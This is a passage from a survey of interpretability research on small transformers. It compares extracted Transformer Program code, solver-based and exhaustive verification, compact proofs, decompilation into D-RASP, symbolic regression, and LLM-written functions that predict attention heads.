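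Digit addition is a better case for code. Quirke and Barez's explanation consists of variables with two, three and ten possible values and a table of 60 combinations, and a Transformer Program could express all of these. The converter would have printed what Quirke and Barez had to infer, although it would have needed several tables to cover the 60 combinations, because each of its tables can take only two variables as input. But the constrained network would first have to learn to add well. Lee and colleagues raised their addition programs' accuracy on complete answers from 2.73% to 76.30%, but they didn't recover an addition algorithm from the code. When they wrote an addition program by hand, they borrowed the three carry states from Quirke and Barez, who had worked out what any correct method of addition must do and then used this to interpret their network.

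Conversion is automatic, which is an advantage when researchers train many networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task, so an explanation of one network may be wrong for the next. The code for each new network would at least be exact, though someone would still have to interpret it. Huang and colleagues could often reduce ordinary transformers to short programs if the networks also handled inputs longer than those in training, but had little success with the others. This suggests that success may depend more on what a network has learned than on the method used to describe it.

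### The four tests

The readings of code and of weights did well on different tests:

| Test | Extracted code | Ordinary weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs | No reported predictions of new mistakes | Quirke and Barez predicted errors on sums such as 445 + 555 |
| Predicting the effect of an edit | No reported edits to the programs | Nanda and colleagues removed waves; Quirke and Barez disabled heads |
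| Locating a fault | Lee and colleagues traced two ranking errors to the weights on a count | Quirke and Barez traced the missed carry to a column the calculation leaves out |
| Stating the algorithm briefly | Achieved for the toy program, but not for Sort, Dyck-2 or frequency ranking | Achieved for modular addition and partly for digit addition |

This doesn't show that weights are easier to read than code. Both arithmetic networks have only one layer, and researchers already knew the mathematics of the tasks they chose. The ranking programs have four layers and often give wrong answers, so they may not contain a neat algorithm.

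The code helped most in locating faults. Lee and colleagues could trace a wrong answer to an exact count and an exact weight, and in a separate counting program they found that the correct answer was missing from the list of possible outputs. In the ranking programs, though, finding the weight didn't show how to fix the fault. The weight that hurts at the second position helps at the first, and changing it would affect every input that contains a 4.

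Surprisingly, neither study tested edits, even though code makes them easy. In the sorting head, someone could change the digit for positions 1 and 2 from 1 to 0, write down which inputs should now give different answers, and then check by running the program on all 19,530 lists of one to six digits.

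## Automated checks: solvers and exhaustive testing

A computer can run a sorting program on all 19,530 lists in its range and compare each output with the correctly sorted list, without anyone reading the code. Checks like this can find the network's own mistakes, which exact conversion carries over into the code.

### Scoring complete answers

Researchers had mostly scored Transformer Programs by token accuracy, which gives credit for partly correct answers. Lee and colleagues also measured sequence accuracy, which counts an answer only if every scored token is right. They trained 2,160 networks on nine tasks and picked the best one for each task. On frequency ranking, the best network got 82.89% of tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers. The gap was wider on addition, where the best network got 75.12% of tokens and 2.73% of complete answers right.

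Part of the gap on addition comes from filler symbols. The sum 19 + 22 has a two-digit answer, but the network has to fill five positions, and the usual scoring also counts the three filler symbols. A network that got all the filler right and both digits wrong would score 60% on this example. Someone who saw only the 75.12% score might try to work out from the code how the network adds, even though it hardly ever adds correctly.

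### How the solver searches for a wrong answer

Sequence accuracy still depends on which inputs are in the test set. To search more widely, Lee and colleagues used an existing tool, Transformer Program Verification, which translates a discretised network into logical constraints for Z3. Z3 is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions together.

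For the Histogram task, the question for inputs of seven values is roughly:

Are there x₁, …, x₇ in {0, …, 5} such that, at some position i, the program's output differs from the number of positions j with xⱼ = xᵢ?

The constraints describe every predicate, lookup table and classifier weight, so the solver can check many inputs at once instead of running them one by one. The definition of the right answer doesn't depend on the training data, so the program must give 7 when a value occurs seven times, even if no training example had the answer 7.

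If the solver finds such an input, Lee and colleagues run the extracted Python on it and accept it as a counterexample only if the Python's answer is also wrong. Otherwise they exclude that input and search again, up to 20 times. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the program is correct on inputs of that length, provided the constraints describe the program and the task accurately.

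Running the Python protects against false alarms but not against missed errors, because when the solver proves that no counterexample exists, there is no counterexample to run it on. A task definition can also be too weak. For frequency ranking, the constraints required the answer to list every distinct value in order of frequency but left out the rule for breaking ties, so a program that broke ties incorrectly could still have passed.

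### Seven copies of 4

The best Histogram program from the first round of training answered every example in its test sample correctly. The solver then found that it fails on an input of seven copies of the value 4. The program should return 7 at every position, but both it and the extracted Python return 6.

A random test is unlikely to include this input, since only six of the 279,936 inputs with seven values repeat a single value throughout. Friedman and colleagues also tested their own Histogram program on a sample of inputs, so its perfect score doesn't rule out a similar failure.

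The counterexample doesn't show why the program fails. Reading the code shows that it counts correctly. For the value 4, one head's predicate selects every position that holds a 4, and the next line adds up the matches and gets seven. The problem is in the file of classifier weights, which has one column for each possible answer. The columns are labelled 1 to 6 because the training data had no example with seven equal values, so the program can't output 7.

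This is a clear case of finding a fault by reading only a few lines of code, but it isn't strong evidence for extracted code in particular. An ordinary transformer trained on the same labels would also be unable to give the missing answer, and anyone could discover this by listing its possible outputs. The code's contribution was to show that the count itself was right.

Lee and colleagues then changed the training data so that 45% of the examples were designed to have high counts. In most of these, all the values were identical, and in the rest, one value filled at least half the positions. They retrained the whole network from five random starting points, and all five networks were right on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven values. They ran this test on the discretised networks, so the result applies to the extracted programs only if the conversion software worked correctly.

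The missing label was only part of the problem. Lee and colleagues also ran another network from before the change, with the same architecture, on all 335,922 inputs, and it failed on 42. Six of these were the inputs with seven equal values. In the other 36, one value occurred six times, although the network already had a label for 6. Lee and colleagues don't trace these 36 errors through the code. All 42 failures involve high counts, which were rare or absent in training, so the list of failures would have been enough to choose the same new examples without reading the program.

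### Results on the other tasks

Lee and colleagues also changed the training for several other tasks, then checked a selected network or program for each. The first two columns of numbers are for the best networks from the first round, and the last two are for the final selection.

| Task | Token accuracy, first round | Sequence accuracy, first round | Sequence accuracy, final | Result of the checks |
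|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 100% | No errors on any input of up to 7 values |
| Sort | 100% | 100% | 100% | No errors on any input of up to 6 values |
| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | Turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | Accepts a sequence with too many closing brackets as completable |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | Errors on sequences of 15 brackets |
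| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% | No errors on any input of up to 7 values |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | Errors on inputs with as few as 2 values |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | Gives 31 for 19 + 22 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | Gives 107 for 9 + 99 |

Some of the test sets changed along with the training data, so the final scores aren't always directly comparable with the first ones.

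On one input, the Dyck-2 program from the first round correctly reported at the eighth bracket that a closing bracket was of the wrong type. One bracket later, it wrongly reported that the sequence could still become balanced, which is impossible after a mismatch. A solver can find such an input without anyone understanding how the program tracks brackets, but someone would have to read the code to find out why the program stopped reporting the mismatch.

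The results for Sort show how much the Histogram repair depended on luck. The first Sort program also scored perfectly on its test sample, but it turned six copies of 3 into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Adding high-count examples at the rate that had worked for Histogram fixed the inputs with six equal values but raised the average number of failures, over five starting points, from 11 to 47.8. After about 30 exploratory runs, Lee and colleagues had one network that made no errors on the 19,530 inputs. Networks trained the same way from other starting points failed on 1 to 68 inputs.

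If the best of 30 networks were chosen by its score on a sample of inputs, it might have scored well by chance. An exhaustive test avoids this problem because it covers every input in the range. The selected network sorts every list of up to six digits from 0 to 4, but the training method can't be relied on to produce another one like it.

### The cost of checking

For the double-histogram program, the solver took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to rule out errors on inputs of total length seven. At length eight it hadn't finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors.

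The total length includes a start marker, so the 100-minute search covered inputs of six values. There are only 46,656 of these, and the solver spent about 0.13 seconds on each. Trying every input was practical at a length where the solver failed, even though solvers are supposed to make that unnecessary. Lee and colleagues caution that one program's running time doesn't establish a general rule.

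Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible too. Each extra value multiplies the number of double-histogram inputs by six. The checks didn't cover inputs of eight values, which were in this program's training data and would have required 1,679,616 more runs. Dyck-2 uses sequences of 15 brackets drawn from four symbols, which gives about 1.07 billion inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sentences.

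Other kinds of program can be checked on sequences of any length. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) worked with C-RASP, a version of RASP built around counting. For example, a C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, and accepts the sequence if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and pass them to a model checker, which tries to prove that a condition holds at every step of every possible run. Because the program carries a few running totals from one position to the next, the checker can reason about a single step instead of listing sequences.

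A search procedure uses the checker to shorten programs without changing what they compute. It generates a smaller program, and the checker either proves it equivalent to the original or returns an input on which the two differ, which guides the next attempt. For balanced brackets, this took 21 rounds and about 70 seconds. The search succeeded within the time limit on 15 of 18 tasks. No method can succeed on every C-RASP program, because it is undecidable even whether a program accepts a trivial set of inputs.

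Jiang and colleagues found these programs by searching directly for code that fitted a set of examples or matched an existing program, not by extracting them from a trained network. A proof for all lengths wouldn't make sense for a Transformer Program, which has a maximum input length. But people could still check each proposed shortening. On the smaller tasks, they could delete an attention head from an extracted program and run every input to see whether any answer changes.

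### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Exhaustive testing can prove that a program is correct on a finite set of inputs, but it requires no insight into the program. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed that someone who understands a network should be able to prove something about its accuracy with much less calculation than exhaustive testing requires.

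Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward block, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the number it attends to most. A brute-force proof can be done without using this explanation, by running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million.

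Their "cubic" proof uses part of the explanation. Softmax produces a weighted average, which lets Gross and colleagues infer the network's answer on a varied input from its answers on simpler ones. Take the input 5, 9, 2, 7. If the network correctly answers 9 on the simpler inputs that end in 7 and contain only 9, 7 and 5, or only 9, 7 and 2, it must also be right on 5, 9, 2, 7. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of the number:

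| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.07 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,384 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,192 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,096 |

The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right. Across 102 kinds of proof, the shorter ones tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

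The choice of proof didn't affect the networks' accuracy. The guarantee drops because a proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. The guarantee also depends on how well the proof is constructed. A better way of bounding sums raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% without making the proof noticeably longer, so a low guarantee doesn't always mean the explanation is poor.

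In the Histogram task, for example, a compact proof about the extracted code might start by showing that the answer at each position depends only on the value there, the position, and how often the value occurs. The proof would then need at most 294 cases (six values × seven positions × seven possible counts) instead of 335,922. But to show this dependence, the reader would have to trace every component that feeds the classifier, which is most of what it means to understand the program. A successful exhaustive test shows that the answers are right, but it isn't evidence that such a shortcut exists.

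Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare explanations. Two earlier teams had studied small networks that learn to combine permutations (ways of reordering a set of objects) and published different accounts of how they work. Wu and colleagues couldn't turn either account into a useful guarantee of accuracy. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects, and checking it was three times faster than brute force. More than half of the networks still lack a strong guarantee, but comparing explanations this way is more demanding than asking which one sounds more convincing.

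Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition left the feed-forward block partly unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises later work that described such a block by listing its output for every input, saying that such a list "does not constitute an insight-rich explanation". The lookup tables in extracted programs are short enough to print, but they are lists of the same kind and don't explain the computation either.

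Compact proofs haven't yet scaled to large networks. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors build up when the proof must allow for the worst possible combination of them. They also admit that their proofs led to no new insights about the networks. Someone also has to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a second model trained to represent the activity in several layers of a network with a single list of features. On small language models, the errors were too large for the method to guarantee anything about a whole network. An extracted program should be easier to check in one respect, because each predicate either matches or doesn't, so small errors can't build up before the classifier adds its decimals.

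### Is a verified program an understood program?

Jiang and colleagues define interpretability for C-RASP as "the existence of an automatic method to analyze C-RASP programs". By that standard, any Transformer Program small enough for exhaustive testing is interpretable, even if nobody has looked at it. This property is useful, but Friedman and colleagues made a different claim, about people reading code.

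Of the four tests of understanding, verification helps with predicting outputs, but a verified black box would be just as easy to predict.

One of the retrained Histogram networks shows how little a correct program's answers can reveal about its method. It is right on all 335,922 inputs, and a reader might assume that it counts each value and reports the count. Lee and colleagues traced its program's scores for seven copies of 4:

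| Contribution to the score | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The count, 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| A sum of counts, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count of seven favours the wrong answer, 6. The program outputs the right answer, 7, only because a later head adds up the counts at all seven positions, and the total, 49, strongly favours 7. Someone who deleted that later head as redundant would probably break the program. The exhaustive test doesn't reveal this, because it checks only the final answers.

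Solvers can contribute more to understanding when people use them to test a summary of the algorithm. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this with two circuits based on Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers, one for quotation marks and one for brackets. For each circuit, Somani trained a small network to imitate it, wrote a short program intended to describe it, and used a solver to look for an input on which the imitation and the program disagreed. Both programs had matched their circuits on every example in the data. The solver verified the bracket program for all inputs in a limited range, but it found a counterexample to the quotation-mark program, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. For that input, the circuit output a single quotation mark and the program output a double one.

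A solver could work directly on an extracted program, without needing an imitation of the network. A reader who thinks that a program "finds the latest earlier occurrence of the final letter and copies the token that follows it" could write that as a few lines of code and ask the solver for an input on which the two give different outputs. This would test whether the summary predicts the program's answers, including its mistakes, but not whether the program reaches them in the way the summary describes, since different algorithms can give the same outputs.

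A proof about one part of a network can also mislead readers about the whole. In a network the size of GPT-2, Somani replaced two attention heads with short programs and verified a small circuit containing one of them. The circuit chose the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. With both replaced heads switched off, the full network still got 1,256 right, because it had another way of doing the task that the proof didn't cover.

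All these checks need a precise definition of the right answer or a precise summary to test. Sorting and counting have such definitions, but nobody can write one for telling places from organisations in news text. A solver can therefore compare Friedman and colleagues' name-finding program only with human-labelled examples.

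## Experiments that shorten the program by giving up exactness

An exact rewrite has to preserve everything a network does, including steps that almost never affect an answer. Researchers can cut much more if they accept that the shorter program will sometimes disagree with the network. They then have to measure how often the two disagree and decide how much disagreement is acceptable in an explanation.

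### Pruning a D-RASP program

Huang and colleagues look for a small part of the exact D-RASP translation that gives nearly the same answers as the whole. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection between components. A closed gate replaces the information on that connection with a constant, which training chooses so as to do as little damage as possible. The search then tries to minimise

(difference from the original network's predictions) + λ × (expected number of open gates)

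A larger λ gives a shorter program that follows the network less closely. Huang and colleagues try many values of λ and get programs ranging from long and accurate to short and rough.

The full translation can have millions of lines, so they never write it out. They first prune connections between whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They then split what remains into separate paths that information can take, prune those, and finally prune individual `select` lines. While pruning, they also replace the changing divisor in layer normalisation with a fixed number.

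Next they simplify the element-wise operations, which contain the feed-forward blocks. They try to replace each function of several variables with a sum of functions of one variable, then replace each of these with a known function from a small library. One library function leaves its input unchanged. Another, called "harden", sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0, so that [0.2, 0.5, 0.3] becomes [0, 1, 0].

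Huang and colleagues treat the tables of numbers in the `select` and `project` lines similarly. They try patterns such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". If no pattern works, they push the entries toward zero and whole numbers, which makes the table easier to read but doesn't explain it.

They judge the result by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the network at every scored position. They count the network as successfully decompiled if some program reaches 90%, and they select the shortest such program. They write that they chose this threshold "based on common sense".

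The 90% threshold is much harder to reach on tasks with long answers. If a program agrees with the network on 99% of tokens and its disagreements are scattered at random, it will match only about 61% of 50-token answers, because 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. When the answer is a single token, as in finding the most frequent character, a program can pass while disagreeing on one answer in ten.

Some of the final programs also fall below the threshold, because the later steps compare a replacement with the pruned program's score rather than the original 90%. A library table only has to keep 95% of that score, and rounding the remaining tables can reduce it to 91%. One program for counting upwards fell from 94% to 86%, and another, which finds the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings, fell from 92% to 80%. These are exceptions, since the average across all the decompiled networks stayed at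 about 95%.

### Six lines that copy a list

One of the clearest results is a program that copies a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. The input might be 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, after which the network has to write 14, 23, 6, 9 and an end marker. Suppose it has already written 14 and 23:

| Lines | What they do | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Store the previous token at each position | The position of 6 in the input stores 23 |
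| 3–4 | Find the position whose stored token equals the current token, and copy the token there | The current token is 23, so the program copies 6 |
| 5 | Give the copied token a high score | 6 gets a high score |
| 6 | Add a fixed score for the end marker and choose the highest total | The program writes 6 |

This is the same two-step mechanism as in the toy program for a1b2b2a, but here it comes from a network trained in the standard way. A special rule for the separator makes the program start with the first number. After the final 9, no number is left to copy, so the fixed score makes the program write the end marker.

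A reader can use these six lines to predict what the program would do on inputs outside the task. In the list 14, 23, 6, 23, 9, two positions store 23. After writing 23, the program would give 6 and 9 equal weight, so it couldn't determine which came next. The match accuracy covers only lists without repeats, so it doesn't show whether the network would do the same.

Every `select` and `project` table in this program has a name from the library. The learned tables had roughly the same diagonal patterns, with some noise. Replacing them raised the program's accuracy on the copying task from 93% to 100%, and its match with the network from 92% to 94%. The 100% and 94% figures are hard to reconcile, because the network copied at least 99% of lists correctly in every range of lengths, so a program that is always right should match it far more than 94% of the time. The two measurements may have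 used different samples.

### What the short programs still leave to the reader

Most of the programs contain some parts that have no name. Across the programs that Huang and colleagues print, the library replaced 34% of the `select` tables, 30% of the `project` tables and 19% of the element-wise functions. People have to interpret the rest by looking at the numbers.

One example is the four-line program for brackets nested at most four deep. At each position, the network has to list every symbol that may come next. Line 1 averages all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. Line 2 applies a function to these shares, line 3 uses the results as scores, and line 4 converts the scores into a yes or no for each symbol.

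Calculating the nesting depth from shares requires a unit, and the start marker provides one because it occurs exactly once. After `(()`, the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets. The share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by 1/4, which equals the start marker's share, so the current depth is 1.

No library function matched line 2, so Huang and colleagues ran it on sample inputs and worked out its rules from the results:

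| Next symbol | When the function permits it |
|---|---|
| Opening bracket | The share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of start markers |
| Closing bracket | There are more opening than closing brackets |
| End of string | There are equally many of each |

These rules fit the samples and make sense for the task. But line 2 is still a small neural network, and the rules are a person's summary of it. The program's match accuracy of 99% was measured with that network in place, so it doesn't directly test the summary. Someone could test the summary by replacing line 2 with the three rules written as code.

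A program can also become much more complex without getting longer. Huang and colleagues decompiled one network at two points in its training, and both programs have nine lines. The network copies lists of 16 symbols in which symbols may repeat but no pair of neighbouring symbols appears twice. The earlier program looks for the current symbol and the previous symbol separately and adds the two sets of scores. The later program combines the latest three symbols into a single variable with an entry for every combination, at least 16³ = 4,096 in total. A `select` table that compares this variable with itself has at least 16.8 million numbers, and Huang and colleagues print only its top-left corner.

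Their program for brackets nested up to 12 deep is longer, at 14 lines, and parts of it offset each other. After a single opening bracket, one function lowers the score for another opening bracket, and a second function raises it by more. A reader can't make sense of either function without the other. Similarly, the counts in Lee and colleagues' ranking programs make sense only as part of the classifier's sum.

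### Which networks have short programs?

Huang and colleagues expected short programs only from networks that generalise to longer inputs. An algorithm such as "copy the token that followed this one" works at any length, while a collection of special cases learned from short inputs usually doesn't. They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of up to 150, and kept the network that generalised best for each task:

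| Type of task | Tasks | Networks that generalised | Of these, successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

None of the six networks that failed to generalise could be decompiled. Three of them were trained on algorithmic tasks: adding binary numbers, copying strings with repeated symbols, and checking whether the number of 1s is even.

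The one-layer and four-layer networks that find the most frequent character were simplified to the same three-line program, although their exact translations were very different. The program averages all the tokens so far, uses each character's share as its score, and picks the character with the highest score. Its match accuracy is 99% for the smaller network and 100%, after rounding, for the larger one. Nearly all of the 16 million lines in the larger network's exact translation were therefore irrelevant to its answers on the inputs tested.

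Some of the nine successes on formal languages are less impressive because the tasks are so simple. Three of the programs use no attention. One is for strings of only 1s, where the next symbol can always be another 1 or the end of the string, so the program is a single line with fixed scores.

Huang and colleagues also found a weaker link between generalising and having a short program when they trained ten networks per task from different random starting points. On the most frequent character task, all ten networks decompiled to the same program. On the task of copying lists with unique pairs, all ten generalised, but only seven could be decompiled. On the task with three interleaved strings, two could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised.

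The five formal-language networks that generalised but couldn't be decompiled are the hardest to explain. All five scored 100% on the longest inputs, but decompilation failed because replacing the divisor in layer normalisation changed their answers too much. One of them handles brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and 12. A short program for depth three exists, so this network may use a similar algorithm in a form that the method can't express.

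There is better evidence that some of the networks that didn't generalise lack a short program. When Huang and colleagues left layer normalisation unchanged and only pruned connections, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90%. For six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones, they also tried requiring a match only on the shorter inputs. Three could then be simplified, but for the other three, match accuracy stayed close to zero once the divisor was fixed. So a network can give the right answers within its training range even when this kind of simplification doesn't work on it.

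A failed search doesn't prove that no short program exists, since a better method or a richer library might find one. But an accurate network need not contain a short algorithm. If it produces its answers through many overlapping special cases, a short program for the task will describe a different way of getting them. Extracted Transformer Programs could also rely on many special cases, and printing them all as Python wouldn't make the list shorter.

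### Fitting formulas to the Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* constrains a network during training and then describes it approximately. In the Discrete Transformer, each variable is a single number, each attention head copies a number from one position, and each small feed-forward network usually combines two numbers. The researchers try to name each head's pattern and find a formula for each small network, rather than list what these parts do on every input.

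They use a set of validation inputs to test whether each head copies from a fixed distance back, such as the previous position, or copies the largest or smallest number among the last few positions. They treat heads that fit neither description as noise, after checking that these heads don't affect the logic of the final programs. For the small networks, they use symbolic regression, which automatically searches for a formula, built from arithmetic operations, that fits the recorded inputs and outputs.

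One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. With x for the current bit and p for the previous one, the extracted code computes:

v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p

It would be hard to recognise the task from these decimals. Multiplying out the brackets and rounding gives x + p − 2xp, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. There are only four possible pairs of bits, so anyone can check that the rounding does no harm:

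| x | p | Output of the extracted code | x + p − 2xp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0 |

A lookup table of these four cases would also be exact, but a formula can concisely describe a function with far too many inputs to list. Symbolic regression fits the formula only to sampled inputs, so the formula may be wrong on others.

On 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs scored 100%, rounded to the nearest percentage point. They scored 99% and 98% on two more, 67% on `div_3` and 2% on `magnetic`. The scores measure how often a program answers the task correctly, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the network failed to learn the task or the extraction failed to describe the network. The researchers also left out tasks whose rules their formulas can't express, such as recognising palindromes,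 so the high success rate applies to tasks that were known to have a suitable formula.

Simplifying the algebra can also remove information about the network. In the program that adds the last two numbers, two heads copy the previous number, and the output gives the first a weight of about 1 and the second about 0.01. The simplified formula, x + p, merges them. It predicts the outputs well, but it doesn't show that disabling the first head would ruin the answer while disabling the second would barely change it. Readers who want to predict the effect of an edit need the longer version.

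A short formula may not be the only one that fits, either. On a task that simulates a spring, the network usually learned to compute each output y from earlier outputs and the inputs x:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When the researchers hid the last two outputs from the network, it learned this instead:

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

Using the first formula to rewrite yₜ₋₁ shows that the formulas give the same results. A formula fitted only to the network's final answers therefore couldn't show which calculation the network performs. The extraction can distinguish them because it also uses information about where each head copies from.

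### Python written by a language model

Researchers can also write approximate descriptions of networks much larger than those Huang and colleagues decompiled. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded the attention patterns of every head in four language models, including GPT-2 and the three-billion-parameter Llama-3B. They gave a language model examples of each pattern and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They then showed it the function's best and worst predictions and let it revise the function once. Producing all 1,664 functions, one per head, cost about $150.

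Each function's score measures how closely its predicted attention weights match the real ones. The score compares the predicted and real weights for every pair of tokens, then divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the function predicts 1 and 0, the score is (0.7 + 0) / (1 + 0.3), or about 0.54. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a score of 0.7 means the function puts about 18% of the attention on the wrong tokens.

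Hayes and colleagues report average scores of 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 0.79 for Llama-3B, using the best function in the library for each head. Their appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 0.61 and 0.67. Either way, a typical function captures most of a head's pattern but misses a noticeable part.

The best function for a head was usually one written for a different head, in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. This suggests that many heads have similar patterns, and that the language model often misinterpreted the examples it was given. Many of the best functions are simple. In GPT-2, a large share of them attend mainly to the first token.

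To test whether the differences matter, Hayes and colleagues replaced the real attention weights in the running models with the functions' predictions, starting with the highest-scoring heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks held up with 30–40% of the heads replaced.

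This is weaker evidence for the explanations than it seems, because deleting the same heads often did just as little damage as replacing them with functions. On the benchmarks, the two methods gave almost equal results until about half the heads in GPT-2, or a third in TinyLlama, had been replaced or deleted. In those ranges, the benchmarks can't show that the functions describe anything the models depend on. Perplexity gives the functions more support, since it was worse with deletion than with replacement at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

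The functions also explain less of the network than an extracted program does. They predict which tokens a head attends to, but the original weights still determine what information the head passes on, and the feed-forward blocks remain unexplained. Because a function takes only the text as input, its prediction stays the same when someone edits an earlier layer, even if the edit changes what the real head attends to. The functions can therefore help predict the network's normal behaviour, but not how a change would spread through it.

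### Training a decompiler on compiled programs

Another group of projects tries to reverse Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into weights. Tracr can compile any number of programs, and the resulting pairs of weights and code are used to train a second network to recover the code from the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen's *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) is one example. Because the correct program is known, researchers can check the decompiler's answer against it instead of judging whether the answer seems plausible.

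But the decompiler learns from unusually tidy networks, in which every variable has its own slot and every component has a purpose. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either property. Huang and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which starts from networks trained in the standard way. Success on compiled weights shows that code can be recovered when it is already there, but not whether a trained network contains such code. A decompiler's output is also a guess until someone compares its behaviour with the network's.

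### What a short program can leave out

The case for lossy simplification is that every useful explanation leaves things out. "This head copies the previous token" is helpful because it ignores two odd entries in the predicate. A reader can learn more about the method from the three-line program for the most frequent character than from the exact translation. The short program also has a measured error rate, which researchers' comments on exact code usually lack.

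Match accuracy is an average over sampled inputs, and the inputs on which a shortened program fails to match the network may be the ones that matter most. Lee and colleagues' Histogram network makes 42 errors on 335,922 inputs. The summary "it counts how often each value occurs" would match the network on 99.99% of those inputs but miss all 42 errors, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that the network never fails.

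Simplification can make a program more accurate than the network it describes. The one-layer network that finds the most frequent character makes occasional mistakes on long strings, while its three-line program is right on practically all of them. Most of their disagreements are therefore probably the network's errors. The short program describes the algorithm that the network approximates, which is what Huang and colleagues wanted to find. Someone looking for the network's faults would also need to know where it departs from that algorithm.

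For small tasks, exact code makes it possible to list every input on which a short summary's answer differs from the network's. The summary and the list together would describe the network's answers exactly. In the Histogram example, the list would have only 42 entries.

This helps only if the list of exceptions is short. If a summary matches a network on 90% of 335,922 inputs, it leaves more than 33,000 exceptions. Unless these follow a pattern, the reader still has to read a long table.

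## Experiments with human and machine readers

Friedman and colleagues call the Python that their method produces "human-readable". Nobody seems to have tested this in a controlled experiment where one group reads extracted transformer code and a comparable group reads something else. In the closest experiments, people read small rule-based models, logic programs, short functions with poor variable names, and code that a tool had reconstructed from compiled software. These experiments can show which features of a program slow readers down or mislead them. None of them compared a transformer written as 700 lines of Python with one presented as tables of weights, so they can't show which is easier to understand.

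### Readers of small models and learned rules

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people simple models of kinds that researchers usually consider interpretable. Participants had to work out a model's output for a given input, and say what the model would predict after a small change to an input whose original prediction they knew. Accuracy on these tasks fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose.

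Extracted programs need many operations. In the program for reversing eight tokens, a reader who has worked out every intermediate value still has to combine 256 classifier weights (32 rows of eight) to find the answer at a single position. Slack and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect people to do this reliably. The result is less informative about editing a program, because their second task changed the input, not the model.

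Naming an intermediate result can also cost readers time. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes experiments with short sets of rules. The researchers varied the length of the rules and how often the same condition recurred. They also varied whether a combination of conditions had its own name or was spelled out wherever the rules needed it. They expected the names to save time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report on this work, found the opposite:

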